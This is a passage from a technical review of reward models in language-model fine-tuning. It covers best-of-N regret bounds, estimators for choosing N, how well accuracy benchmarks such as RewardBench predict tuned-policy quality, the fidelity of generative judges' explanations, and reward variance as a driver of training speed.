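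2. Imagine a selector that imitates the capped policy by accepting or rejecting the N draws one by one. The chance that it accepts none of them is at most about e^(−N/M). Best-of-N takes the highest-scoring of the same draws, so under the learned reward it wins at least as often as the imitator.
3. Judge best-of-N by the true reward again. Selection multiplies any response's probability by at most N, so this changes the win rate by at most N · ε.

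The total is (M + N) · ε + E_M + e^(−N/M), up to constants, and choosing M = N / log(1/ε) reduces the last term to ε. The example satisfies the third step's limit. At N = 10, the win rate is 88% under the learned reward and 79% under the true one, a gap of 9 points, and the limit is 10 × 0.0198, or about 20 points.

The full bound is informative only when ranking errors are rare. In the example, E_M doesn't reach zero for the policy that always answers with C until N = 21, and the other term is then 1.6, which is larger than any possible win-rate regret. If D appeared once in 20,000 draws instead of once in 100, ε would be 0.0001, N = 49 would be enough to cover the comparator, and the bound would be 0.045 times the constant.

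Sriraman and Block prove that for any method that samples from the reference policy and reads the learned scores, there is a problem on which its regret is at least of order M · ε + E_M, even at the most favourable M. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is therefore optimal for win rate up to a logarithmic factor. To construct the problem for a given method, they find a set of responses that has a total reference probability of at most ε and that the method rarely selects. They then raise the true reward of these responses and choose a comparator that favours them. The pairwise error stays below ε, and the learned scores do not show that these responses are better. The proof assumes that no single response has positive probability, which is a reasonable approximation for long texts but not for the four-response example.

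Developers often measure win rates against a different model, such as GPT-4, instead of their own reference policy. The guarantee extends to this case if no response is more than L times as likely under that model as under the reference policy, but the error term grows by a factor of L. For long responses, L could be very large because small differences in token probabilities multiply.

### Choosing at random from the top fraction

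Best-of-N still fails at large N when the aim is a high win rate, as the fall to 33% in the example shows. Sriraman and Block propose a small change to prevent this. The developer draws N responses, keeps the highest-scoring N/M of them, and returns one of these at random. The win-rate regret is then at most a constant times

E_M + M · ε + 1/N

so more draws only improve the guarantee. With M = 5, the top fifth of the reference policy's responses in the example consists of C and D, and as N grows, D's share approaches 5%. The average true reward approaches 1.75 and the win rate 86%, both higher than best-of-N achieves at any N. But M = 5 suits this example unusually well, because the cut-off falls exactly between B and C. With M = 100, the method would almost always return D at large N. A developer has to tune M just as they would tune N, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to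 remain the usual choice where protection against a large N is unnecessary.

They also prove that the χ² method can be worse than selection from the top fraction on win rate by any factor, even with the best settings for both. In the example, the χ² method's win rate never exceeds 75%. It gives D extra weight for its score of 5, whereas selection from the top fraction treats D like any other response above the cut-off.

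### Rare errors with a large cost

A small pairwise error does not limit the regret in average reward. If D's true reward were −300 instead of −3, the order of the responses would be unchanged, so the pairwise error would still be 2% and best-of-4 would still win 74% of its comparisons. But its average true reward would be −10.4, compared with −2.3 for the reference policy. Lowering D's reward further would increase the regret without limit.

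Sriraman and Block prove a general version that applies to every selection method. In one instance of their construction, a tenth of the responses tie for the highest learned score. Nine-tenths of this group have a true reward of v, and all other responses, inside and outside the group, have a true reward of zero. The pairwise error is just under 1%. Because the learned scores do not distinguish between responses in the group, a random choice from it loses v/10 on average compared with a policy that picks only the good ones. The loss in win rate is 5 points whatever v is, but the loss in reward grows without limit as v increases. The result requires rewards with no upper limit, whereas Huang and colleagues assume a known maximum.

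The two papers reach different conclusions about best-of-N because one considers average reward and the other considers win rate. Bounding the average reward requires a measure that reflects the size of errors, such as squared error, while bounding the win rate requires only the ranking. When answers are either right or wrong, the two goals coincide, because the policy with the higher accuracy also has the higher win rate against the reference policy. For example, raising accuracy by 10 points over the reference policy gives a win rate of exactly 55%.

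### Estimating the value at each N

These bounds depend on errors and coverage that nobody knows, so a developer can't use them to choose N. The developer can estimate the value at each N from data. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with one labelled response per prompt, plus a pool of further responses that need scores but no labels. The labels can record any outcome of interest, such as a correct answer or a user's approval.

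The labelled responses come from the reference policy, so the estimate needs importance weights. For best-of-N, these depend only on a response's rank, so a developer can estimate them even for a commercial model that does not reveal its probabilities:

w(y) = (F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N) / (F(y) − F⁻(y))

As before, F(y) is the probability that a fresh draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. Both can be estimated from the scored pool, and the same pool can be used for every N.

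Averaging each label times its weight gives an unbiased estimate, but a noisy one at large N, where a few responses carry most of the weight. Schweisthal and colleagues therefore start from a model that predicts the labels and use the weights only to correct its mistakes:

estimated value = average of [predicted reward of the best-of-N choice + w(y) · (observed reward − predicted reward)]

If the learned reward is the predictor in the example, the predicted value at N = 4 is 1.65. The only correction comes from D, which has a weight of 3.94 and an error of −8, and appears once in a hundred labelled responses. The correction averages −0.32, which brings the estimate to the true value of 1.33. At N = 100 the prediction is 3.90, D's weight is 63, and the average correction of −5.07 brings the estimate to −1.17. The estimate is right on average even though the predictor is badly wrong, but if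 the labelled sample contains no D, the correction is zero.

Choosing the N with the highest estimated performance is risky because a noisy estimate can be high by luck. Schweisthal and colleagues' safe-improvement rule computes a lower confidence limit on each candidate N's gain over the reference policy, with margins widened to account for comparing several candidates. It picks the N with the highest limit, or stays at N = 1 if no limit is above zero. With enough data, the chance of choosing an N that performs worse than the reference policy is at most about 5% at the usual confidence level.

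The rules were tested on GSM8K with 3,973 labelled responses, one for each prompt, and values of N up to 256. The table gives the average change in accuracy on separate test problems, in percentage points. Harm is the share of 100 repetitions in which the chosen N did worse than the reference policy.

| Reward model and reference policy | Always N = 256 | Highest estimate | Safe improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
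| OASST, Gemma-2-2B | +4.2 | +4.5 | +4.0 |
| OASST, Llama-3.2-3B | −0.5 (harm 100%) | −0.1 (harm 53%) | −0.05 (harm 12%) |
| OASST, Qwen3.5-4B | −1.5 (harm 100%) | −0.8 (harm 73%) | −0.2 (harm 14%) |
| Skywork, Gemma-2-2B | +23.7 | +22.9 | +20.6 |
| Skywork, Llama-3.2-3B | +15.9 | +15.1 | +14.1 |
| Skywork, Qwen3.5-4B | +3.1 | +2.9 | +2.2 |

For Qwen with OASST, no candidate N beat the reference policy, so it was best not to select at all. The safe rule reduced harmful choices from 73% to 14%. With the more accurate Skywork reward model, N = 256 was a good choice for all three reference policies, and the rule's caution led to a loss of 0.9 to 3.1 points.

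Harm rates of 12% and 14% are still well above 5%. The guarantee holds for large samples, but at N = 256 the weights reduce the 3,973 labelled responses to an effective sample of only about 25. The 95% intervals contained the true value between 75% and 90% of the time. When Schweisthal and colleagues applied the safe rule to the plain weighted average of the labels, without a predictor, harm fell to 1% or less. But these estimates were noisier, which made the rule more cautious, and with Skywork and Llama the gain dropped from 14.1 to 8.9 points. A developer considering N = 256 could label some of the responses that best-of-256 returns, which removes the need for weights but requires new labels for each large N considered.

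## How well accuracy benchmarks predict the tuned policy

Developers choosing a reward model usually know its accuracy on a public benchmark but rarely have an estimate of the tuned policy's value. The guarantees for best-of-N give some reason to trust accuracy, though they do not cover PPO. Researchers have therefore measured the accuracy of several reward models, tuned a policy on each, and checked whether the more accurate reward models produced better policies.

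The best-known benchmark, RewardBench (2024), contains 2,985 prompts on chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning, each with a preferred and a rejected response.

### Ten reward models that take turns as the true reward

Wen and colleagues trained their ten reward models on about 105,000 comparisons, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the true reward for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations but required only ten PPO policies. They measured accuracy on RewardBench and measured the outcome with the normalised drop ratio, which compares the gain from the learned reward with the gain from the true one. Best-of-N drew 1,280 responses per prompt, and PPO ran without a KL penalty.

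More accurate reward models tended to give better policies. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and policy quality, which equals 1 when the two rankings agree completely, was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. Wen and colleagues also took the most accurate candidate for each true reward, looked up the rank of its policy, and averaged one divided by that rank. This average would be 1 if the policy always ranked first and 0.5 if it always ranked second. The averages were 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO.

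The Spearman correlation of 0.61 for PPO is less certain than its two decimal places suggest. In a later comparison of KL penalties, the same reward models gave a correlation of 0.48 with no penalty.

Wen and colleagues also varied which model wrote the test responses. Accuracy was not consistently more predictive when the responses came from the model to be tuned. Responses from that model gave correlations of 0.64 for best-of-N and 0.65 for PPO, while responses from Vicuna-7B, an unrelated policy, gave 0.70 and 0.53. The quality of the paired responses mattered more. The most informative pairs matched a middling response with a poor one for best-of-N, and a very good response with a middling one for PPO. Wen and colleagues attribute this to PPO's more aggressive optimisation, which makes high-reward responses common, so that errors among them do more harm. This agrees with the theory of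 weighted prediction error.

The choice of prompts mattered too. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the best-of-N outcome on mathematics, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on other kinds of prompt. With PPO, even mathematics accuracy barely predicted the mathematics outcome, with a correlation of 0.15. Best-of-N treats each prompt separately, but PPO changes a single set of weights, so training on one kind of prompt can alter the answers to another.

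The table shows how well several cheap scores predicted the outcome. All but the top row use newly sampled responses.

| Cheap score | Spearman, best-of-N | Spearman, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy, five responses per prompt | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| ξ, a rank correlation, five responses per prompt | 0.68 | 0.69 |
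| Expected calibration error, five responses per prompt | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Going from two responses per prompt to five improved prediction a little. Some of that gain came from having more data, but with the total number of responses held fixed, more responses per prompt were still generally better than more prompts. The advantage is smaller for a benchmark that has to pay annotators, since ranking five responses takes many more comparisons than ranking two. With the number of noisy comparisons held equal, extra responses per prompt improved prediction for best-of-N only up to a point and did not significantly improve it for PPO. Accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs predicted best-of-N results better than every other score, so the content of a benchmark's pairs can matter more than the number of responses per prompt.

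Calibration error barely predicted how well the tuned policy performed. A reward model is well calibrated if the gap between two responses' scores accurately predicts how often it ranks such pairs correctly. For example, the Bradley–Terry formula turns a gap of 2 into a probability of 88%, so the model should rank about 88% of the pairs with that gap correctly. Doubling every score would ruin the calibration, but the scale of the scores doesn't affect which response best-of-N picks or which policy PPO aims for without a KL penalty. Calibration may matter more in training with a penalty.

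Real reward models differ for reasons other than flipped labels, so Wen and colleagues trained two more groups of reward models. In one, the base models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and in the other, the reward models were trained on increasing portions of the data. For best-of-N, accuracy predicted the outcome much less well in the group with different amounts of data. They suggest that the reward models in that group had accuracies too similar to tell them apart.

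### What accuracy would mean if errors were random noise

Wen and colleagues use a simple model to work out how much of an apparent improvement should be real at a given accuracy. They suppose that

r̂ = r* + z

where the noise z is independent of the true reward r*, and both follow normal distributions with mean zero. A high learned score then comes partly from quality and partly from luck. Among responses with a learned score of c, the average true reward is c multiplied by

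real share = σ_true² / (σ_true² + σ_noise²)

where the σs are the standard deviations of the true reward and the noise. If the two are equal, half of any rise in the learned reward is real.

Accuracy depends on the same quantity. For two random responses, the gap in true reward and the gap in learned reward are normal variables with a correlation ρ equal to the square root of the real share. Two such variables have the same sign with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is the reward model's accuracy. Wen and colleagues solved the relation numerically, but rearranging this standard formula gives it exactly:

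real share = sin²(π · (accuracy − ½))

The model also predicts the normalised drop ratio for best-of-N. Selecting by the learned reward captures the same fraction ρ of the gain from selecting by the true reward for every N.

| Accuracy | Real share of the learned gain | Fraction of the possible best-of-N gain |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 70% | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.65 | 0.81 |
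| 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 |

If real errors were like this, a developer would only need to know the reward model's accuracy. The true reward would always rise in proportion to the learned reward, so no amount of optimisation could make the policy worse than the reference policy.

The experiments depart from the model in both respects. Some reward models lie well off the predicted curve, with a larger or smaller real share than others of the same accuracy. When the reward model with no flipped labels served as the true reward, increasing N in best-of-N selection hardly ever lowered the true reward. When the reward model with 15% of its labels flipped was used instead, the true reward fell noticeably for nearly all the candidates, including some about as accurate as those in the first case, and random noise cannot cause such a fall.

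The model fits the four-response example even less well. The example's accuracy of 98% implies a real share of about 99%, but at N = 100 the average learned reward is 3.17 higher than under the reference policy and the average true reward is 1.82 lower. The whole error falls on the worst response, so the errors are not independent of quality.

### Human votes on nine tuned policies

Frick and colleagues tuned nine policies by direct preference optimization and tested which easily computed scores would have predicted people's votes on them. The scores come from their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has 12 metrics and covers 12 domains. Seven of the metrics use 16,038 earlier votes by 6,120 people on responses from 20 strong models. The other five use 2,555 prompts with checkable answers on general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and instruction following.

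Ordinary accuracy on the human votes best predicted the quality of the tuned policies, with a correlation of 0.77. Frick and colleagues also used each reward model to rank the 20 strong models, but how closely this ranking matched the voters' ranking had almost no correlation with the quality of the tuned policies. They suggest accuracy works better because it is more fine-grained. A reward model can score many individual answers wrongly and still rank the models correctly, because its errors average out over thousands of prompts, whereas tuning uses its scores on every prompt.

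Accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories predicted the votes slightly better than its average accuracy did. When Frick and colleagues put the categories on a common scale and gave the most weight to those where a reward model did worst, the correlation between accuracy and the votes rose from 0.77 to a peak of 0.80. Their explanation is that tuning can exploit a weakness in any one domain, but with only nine policies, the rise is too small to confirm this.

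Among the tests with checkable answers, mathematics was the most predictive domain. The most predictive metric was the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the scores separate correct from incorrect answers. These results depend heavily on individual reward models. Calculated from the published figures, the correlation between average accuracy on checkable answers and the final votes is about 0.60, but it drops to about 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B, which did best on both.

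RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes. Frick and colleagues take this as a sign that the older benchmark no longer separates the best reward models. But they had chosen the nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores. The remaining differences in score are therefore small and may reflect little more than noise or tuning to the benchmark.

### More accurate reward models with worse policies

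An early experiment suggested that a more accurate reward model could produce a worse policy. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used PPO to tune small T5 language models to give relevant, factual and complete answers to ambiguous questions. They saved reward models at many points in training, from 2 steps to more than 5,000, with accuracies from 44% to 77%. For all three qualities, moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies. Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate ones had overfitted. They also note that the best reward models for relevance gave higher and more varied rewards. Razin and colleagues later developed reward variance into a fuller explanation.

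The experiment's weak point is its judges of the policies, three separate reward models with accuracies of 70% for relevance, 78% for factuality and 71% for completeness. The best reward models under test reached 69%, 77% and 70%. A judge barely more accurate than the candidates cannot reliably show that the most accurate candidate trained a worse policy, because the judge may be wrong.

Malik and colleagues provide stronger evidence with RewardBench 2. Its 1,865 prompts cover factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. Most prompts come with one good response and three bad ones, so random guessing earns 25% instead of 50%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, which makes it less likely that reward models have already trained on them. Reward models score about 20 points lower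 than on the original RewardBench. (*RewardEval*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, has the same abstract word for word except for the benchmark's name. It is evidently the same work, so its results should not count as a separate confirmation.)

The new benchmark predicted best-of-N performance well. Malik and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT and had each of 113 reward models pick one. Benchmark score correlated with average task performance at 0.87. The researchers deliberately used a fairly weak policy because most of the 16 responses from stronger ones were already correct, which left little for a reward model to improve. The high correlation may therefore not hold for a developer who starts from a stronger model.

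Results with PPO were very different. Malik and colleagues tuned the same Tulu policy with each of 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 before tuning. The best-of-16 and PPO scores in the table are averages over somewhat different sets of tasks, so they are comparable only within a column.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built from Tulu models, trained on similar prompts to the policy | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
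| Three built from Tulu, deliberately weak | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built from Tulu, trained only on other prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Among the nine reward models in the top row, benchmark scores differed by almost 19 points, but PPO produced practically equal policies. The best policy, at 60.7, came from a reward model that scored only 55.5. The three reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 responses, but PPO with them barely improved the policy. One of them produced a policy with an average of 56.4, the same as the policy from a deliberately weak reward model that scored 28 points lower on the benchmark.

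Malik and colleagues attribute this failure to lineage, meaning the sequence of models from which the reward model and the policy descend. The match has to be close, because Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model and differ only in their later training. The training prompts cannot explain why the Llama-based reward models failed, since all three had trained on the Tulu preference data, alone or with other data. But the evidence for a lineage effect comes from three reward models in one other family, and the experiment does not show what causes the effect. Reward models also had to use the same tokenizer as the policy, which excluded most other families from the test.

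The PPO scores may also hide some differences between reward models, because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint they found for each one over a range of settings. A reward model that improved the policy early and damaged it later would look as good as one that never damaged it. This is a fair test for a developer who checks the policy often and stops in time, but a less careful developer might see a larger gap between reward models.

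The correlation between a benchmark and later performance can depend heavily on which reward models are in the sample. In the published scores, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and the PPO outcome is 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but −0.72 without the three deliberately weak ones. Among the nine in the top row it is −0.26, although their PPO scores are so close that this is probably noise. The correlation between RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 is still positive, at 0.65, across the 14 reward models that remain when the weak ones are removed.

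Other accuracy benchmarks would not have solved the problem. Across the same 17 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores had correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 with scores on the original RewardBench, RM-Bench and both parts of PPE. The Llama-based reward models that failed in PPO scored high on all of these benchmarks. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a successful reward model's training recipe to one's own base model instead of downloading the highest-scoring reward model.

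### Judges that are right for the wrong reasons

Some newer reward models write an explanation before they choose between two responses. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) used two of these generative reward models to tune the same Qwen3-8B policy with PPO. For each prompt, the reward model compared the policy's answer with a fixed answer from another model. The policy received a reward of 1 if its answer won and −1 if it lost or was much longer than the fixed answer.

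The judges Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B had almost identical accuracy on three benchmarks. Qwen3-14B scored 74.1% on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written comments, 87.9% on a version of RewardBench 2 with pairs of responses, and 65.2% on PPE's human votes. RRM-32B scored 74.7%, 88.5% and 65.1%, respectively. The learned reward rose steadily with both judges, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

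Lai and colleagues looked for the cause in the judges' explanations. In one of their examples, a user says that a presentation went terribly. A judge could correctly prefer the kind reply to the clinical one, but do so because it has bullet points. A policy trained with this judge might learn to write bullet points instead of showing empathy. To measure how often judges choose correctly for the wrong reason, they had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair, based on the correct label or on several human reviews. Gemini then checked whether the judge's explanation identified the same decisive difference. On HelpSteer3, the explanations failed this check for 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

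The fidelity score is the share of pairs for which both the label and the explanation are right. New judges were also trained from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, with rewards either for correct labels alone or only for correct labels with sound explanations. The policy's score is its average over eight benchmarks, which was 53.9 before tuning.

| Judge | Label accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Fidelity score, HelpSteer3 | Tuned policy |
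|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on labels | 72.9 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on labels and explanations | 73.1 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on labels | 75.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on labels and explanations | 76.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 30.6 | Collapsed |

Across these judges, label accuracy had a correlation of 0.37 with the policy's performance, and the fidelity score had a correlation of 0.95. The other two benchmarks gave similar results, with correlations of 0.38 for accuracy and 0.92 for fidelity on RewardBench 2, and 0.22 and 0.96 on PPE's votes.

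Most of the gap comes from RRM-32B. Without it, the figures in the table give correlations of 0.81 for label accuracy and 0.90 for the fidelity score. A test that could identify judges likely to ruin a policy would be very useful, but one collapse is not enough to show that the fidelity score would identify others. Qwen3-14B is also a counterexample among the remaining judges, because training it on labels alone lowered its fidelity score by more than four points, yet the resulting policy did slightly better.

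It is also unclear what the score measures. During tuning, the policy receives only the judge's verdict, so a bad explanation matters only if it reflects a bad reason for the verdict. A judge could also give a valid reason that differs from Gemini's. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this but think it rarely matters, because other strong models mostly agree with the reference explanations. They also compared Gemini's decisions with those of human annotators on 53 examples and found close agreement (F1 of 0.90). The results from the two judges trained on explanations are stronger evidence for the method, since each judge produced a policy about two points better than the policy from the same-sized judge trained on labels alone.

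### Preferences that differ between users

Accuracy may predict less about the tuned policy when the developer wants to please a particular user instead of an average one. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of responses to real users' questions, along with lists of what each user wanted from an answer. In each pair, the preferred response addresses the user's list and the rejected one was written to avoid it. Human annotators rated both kinds highly for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, but for meeting the user's wishes they gave the preferred responses about 4.9 out of 5 and the rejected ones about 1.5. The best reward model chose correctly 76% of the time in its strongest domain.

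In the main test, the reward models were given neither the list nor the user's history, so they could beat chance only where a user's wishes overlapped with what people want in general. Accuracy on this benchmark also partly measures general quality, because the rejected responses were slightly worse in that respect, with helpfulness scores of 4.3 to 4.6 compared with about 4.9 for the preferred ones.

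Ma and colleagues tested whether the benchmark predicts tuning outcomes by using six reward models with a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. A larger language model judged the tuned policy's answers against each user's list. The Spearman correlation between benchmark accuracy and outcome was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two older personalised test sets. On NDCG, which gives extra weight to the top of a ranking, the new benchmark scored 0.92 and 0.93, compared with 0.66 to 0.70 for the older sets.

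Six reward models are too few to support Ma and colleagues' description of their benchmark as a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy. A random ordering of six would match or beat a Spearman correlation of 0.37 about a quarter of the time, and 0.26 about a third of the time. The paper's narrow confidence intervals are for each reward model's accuracy on around a thousand pairs, so adding pairs would narrow them further without better showing whether accuracy predicts the outcome. The comparison with older test sets also favours the new benchmark, because the final evaluation uses the same questions and lists of wishes.

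### How much the correlations can establish

The table gives a rough 95% interval for each correlation, based on the number of reward models. It leaves out Wen and colleagues' experiment, because their 90 combinations reuse the same ten reward models and are far from independent.

| Experiment | Reward models | Judge of the outcome | Correlation | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues, best-of-16 | 113 | Task benchmarks | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
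| Malik and colleagues, PPO | 17 | Task benchmarks | 0.72 | 0.36 to 0.89 |
| Frick and colleagues, direct preference optimization | 9 | Human votes | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Lai and colleagues, PPO, label accuracy | 7 | Task benchmarks | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| Ma and colleagues, PPO | 6 | Language model | 0.37 | −0.63 to 0.91 |

Only the best-of-16 result is at all precise. The intervals for the others overlap so much that the 0.37 in Lai and colleagues' experiment is compatible with the 0.77 in Frick and colleagues'. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if the reward models were independent, when many share a base model or training data. Frick and colleagues also picked accuracy as the best of many combinations of metric and domain after seeing the results, and the interval for 0.77 does not account for this.

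The experiments also measure policy quality differently. Wen and colleagues judged policies with reward models closely related to the ones being tested, and most of the others used task benchmarks or a language model. Only Frick and colleagues used human votes, but they tuned their policies on a fixed set of responses from the untuned model, so their reward models never scored the new responses that a policy produces as it changes, which is where PPO is most likely to find errors. None of these experiments combined PPO with human votes on the resulting policy, although that is close to how InstructGPT's developers trained and judged their model.

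Accuracy tends to separate bad reward models from decent ones better than it separates decent ones from each other. Wen and colleagues widened the range of accuracy among their reward models by flipping labels, and Malik and colleagues included three that they had deliberately made weak. Both choices make it easier to find a high correlation between accuracy and policy performance. A developer comparing the top few entries on a leaderboard is choosing among much closer scores. For best-of-N, a higher score is still some evidence of a better result. For PPO, the RewardBench 2 results suggest that a gap of several points matters less than whether the reward model and the policy come from the same lineage.

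## How the optimiser and its strength change the verdict

A benchmark gives a reward model a single score, but the same reward model can produce a good policy in one training run and a poor one in another. The result depends on how quickly the policy learns from the reward and on how far the developer pushes the policy from its starting point.

### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Consider the simplest kind of policy, in which each response to a prompt has its own adjustable number, called a logit. A response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. Without a KL penalty, policy-gradient training changes the logit of response y at the rate

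π(y) · (r(y) − average of r under π)

A response's logit changes quickly only if the response is fairly common and its score is far from the average. If all the common responses have nearly the same score, the policy hardly changes. Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, the variance of the reward model's scores over the current policy's responses to a prompt. For this simple policy, the length of the gradient is at most the square root of the reward variance.

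In the four-response example, the learned reward has a variance of 0.78 under the reference policy and the gradient has a length of 0.45. Suppose a developer divides every score by 100. The ranking stays the same, and so do the accuracy and every best-of-N choice. But the gradient is now 100 times shorter, so training with the same step size takes 100 times as long to reach the same policy. (With a KL penalty, β must also shrink by a factor of 100, or the target policy changes too.)

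Razin and colleagues prove a similar result for language models. The time that training needs to raise the average of any reward, including the true one, by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance of the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts)^(−1/3)

A small gradient at the start doesn't prove that training will be slow, because the gradient could grow quickly. The proof rules this out by showing that the higher derivatives are also small when the variance is low. The result gives only a minimum training time. Dividing the scores by 100 raises that minimum by a factor of about 22, while the simple policy takes 100 times as long to train.

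A perfectly accurate reward model, such as the true reward divided by 100, can therefore improve a policy very slowly. A reward model that scores C at 1, D at 0.03, A at 0.02 and B at 0.01 ranks only three of the six pairs correctly, because it puts the best response first but the other three in reverse order. Yet at the start of training it raises the policy's true value 34 times as fast as the scaled-down true reward does. With 1,000 responses, a reward model of this kind would rank only 0.2% of pairs correctly and could still improve the policy quickly, as long as the starting policy gave the best response reasonably often.

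Razin and colleagues show that at almost any level of accuracy, policies learn quickly from some reward models and slowly from others, so accuracy is not itself a bad sign. Best-of-N uses no gradient, so slow learning is not a concern with it.

The reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Suppose a reward model gives C a score of 1 and everything else −1. Under the reference policy, which gives C 19% of the time, the variance is 0.62. Under a policy that gives C once in a million responses, it is 0.000004. A second reward model that gives the high score to another good response could work much better for that policy. Razin and colleagues prove that, for some pairs of reward models, which one trains a policy better depends on the starting policy, even when the starting policies have the same true value. Low variance may explain the lineage effect that Malik and colleagues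 found with PPO.

### Experiments on reward variance

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, using the reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. They also made a compressed copy of the true reward by multiplying its scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which preserves the ranking of responses to each prompt.

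To compare the rewards fairly, the researchers divided each reward's scores by the standard deviation of those scores over 5,000 responses to 500 prompts. On this scale, the reward variance is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt rather than differences between prompts.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's own responses | Accuracy, UltraFeedback responses |
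|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% own responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 66% | 73% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 62% | 75% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The policies were trained with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that subtracts from each response's score the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. Training on the compressed true reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. Training on a learned reward model even raised the true reward faster at first than training on the true reward itself, a lead that lasted about one pass through the training prompts. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and sometimes fell. The comparison therefore favours a learned reward model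 only for short training runs.

Reward variance predicted early progress well in this experiment but less well in three others with a smaller policy. The table gives each measure's correlation with the rise in true reward after the first half-pass through the prompts. The last column averages the variance with both kinds of accuracy.

| Experiment | Reward variance | Accuracy, own responses | Variance and accuracy |
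|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, first tuned on the reward models' data | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, another true reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

Each correlation comes from only six rewards, one of which the researchers built to have low variance. In the third experiment, the five ordinary reward models had nearly equal variances, so variance could not distinguish between them. The combined measure did best in all four experiments, which makes sense because the policy has to learn quickly and learn the right thing.

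In another experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models with up to 8 billion parameters to tune several policies. The table gives the rise in true reward for three small policies. The first two had been fine-tuned on UltraFeedback beforehand.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
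| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

Each policy did best with a different reward model. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all three policies, and the score it gave rose the most, but it was the least accurate, so the true reward did not rise to match. The evidence that the best reward model depends on the policy is weaker for larger policies. With three policies of about 3 billion parameters, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was best for all three, although its lead on one was within the variation between runs.

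### What normalisation repairs

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation removes the effect of dividing the rewards by 100, but not the whole problem. A group with learned rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 2 has normalised scores of −0.90, −0.90, 0.30 and 1.51, whether or not the rewards are first divided by 100. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) doubled the reward for correct answers in some groups as a bonus for consistency, and the division cancelled the bonus almost exactly.

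Even without GRPO, rescaling all rewards by the same factor may matter little in practice. Gao and colleagues point out that the Adam optimiser, which most developers use, adjusts its steps to the size of recent gradients. But unlike GRPO, which divides by each group's own standard deviation, Adam cannot undo a compression that affects only some prompts, such as the one in Razin and colleagues' compressed true reward.

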